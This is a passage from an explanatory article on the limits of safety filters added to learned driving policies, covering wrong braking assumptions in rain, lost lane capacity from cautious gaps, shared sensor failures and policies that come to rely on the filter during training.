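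### What the added layer can get wrong

A filter relies on an explicit model, which model-free training avoided. Suppose rain halves the braking of both cars in the last row of the car-following table, from 8 to 4 m/s². With b still set to 8 m/s², the filter calculates a margin of 6.25 metres. But if both cars braked fully, the following car would need 50 metres to stop and would have only 42.5. The policy's commands may also be wrong in the rain, but the filter's proof can't guarantee safety if its value for b is wrong.

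The filter's model can be much simpler than one for driving the whole route, though. It only has to predict how much room the car needs in the worst case, not exactly where the car will go, and engineers can choose cautious values. A carmaker could set b₁ in the responsibility-sensitive formula to 4 m/s², for example, to allow for wet roads.

Setting b₁ to the cautious value of 4 increases the minimum gap at 20 m/s from 22 to 40 metres. If every car is 5 metres long and keeps the minimum gap, a lane's capacity falls from about 2,670 cars an hour to 1,590. Other drivers also tend to move into a larger gap, and the filter then brakes to open it again. In simulations by Lichtlé and colleagues, the gaps opened by their controller reduced the flow of traffic, and human drivers cut into some of them. An engineer can have the filter estimate the road's grip and adjust b₁, but then the proof depends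 on that estimate.

Perception errors are harder to guard against, because both layers may depend on the same sensors. If the cameras miss a pedestrian, the policy doesn't brake and the filter treats the road as empty. Suppose each layer misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million. If a shared cause such as low sun accounts for a tenth of each layer's misses, both miss the same pedestrian about once in 10,000, or 100 times as often. In Ivanov and colleagues' hallway, a filter using the same lidar as the policy would also have received readings of open space where there was a wall.

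A second sensor type, such as radar, reduces this risk if its errors have different causes. NVIDIA says the CLA's two systems provide redundancy in sensing as well as planning, but only measurement can establish how independent their errors are.

The last problem arises when engineers add a filter to a policy that was trained without one, and whose commands therefore always took effect. The policy may now request acceleration while the car brakes, and the car ends up in states that were rare in training, such as driving slowly behind a lorry it would have overtaken. The policy may also keep commanding more than the filter allows, much as the pilot did in the X-62A, and cause a similar oscillation.

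Developers can avoid this by including the filter in training. *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained with a short-range safety check that overruled dangerous choices in simulated motorway traffic. According to the paper, the check also made learning more efficient and more stable because it kept the learner from trying obviously bad commands.

But a policy trained this way can come to depend on the filter. If the filter always brakes in time, requesting full acceleration behind a slow car doesn't lower the policy's reward, so training doesn't correct it. Lichtlé and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the gap was small or large enough to trigger one of their fixed rules. The penalty trains the policy to stay away from the limits by itself, so the filter intervenes less often. It also ties the policy to those limits, so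 engineers may have to retrain the policy if they later change the filter.
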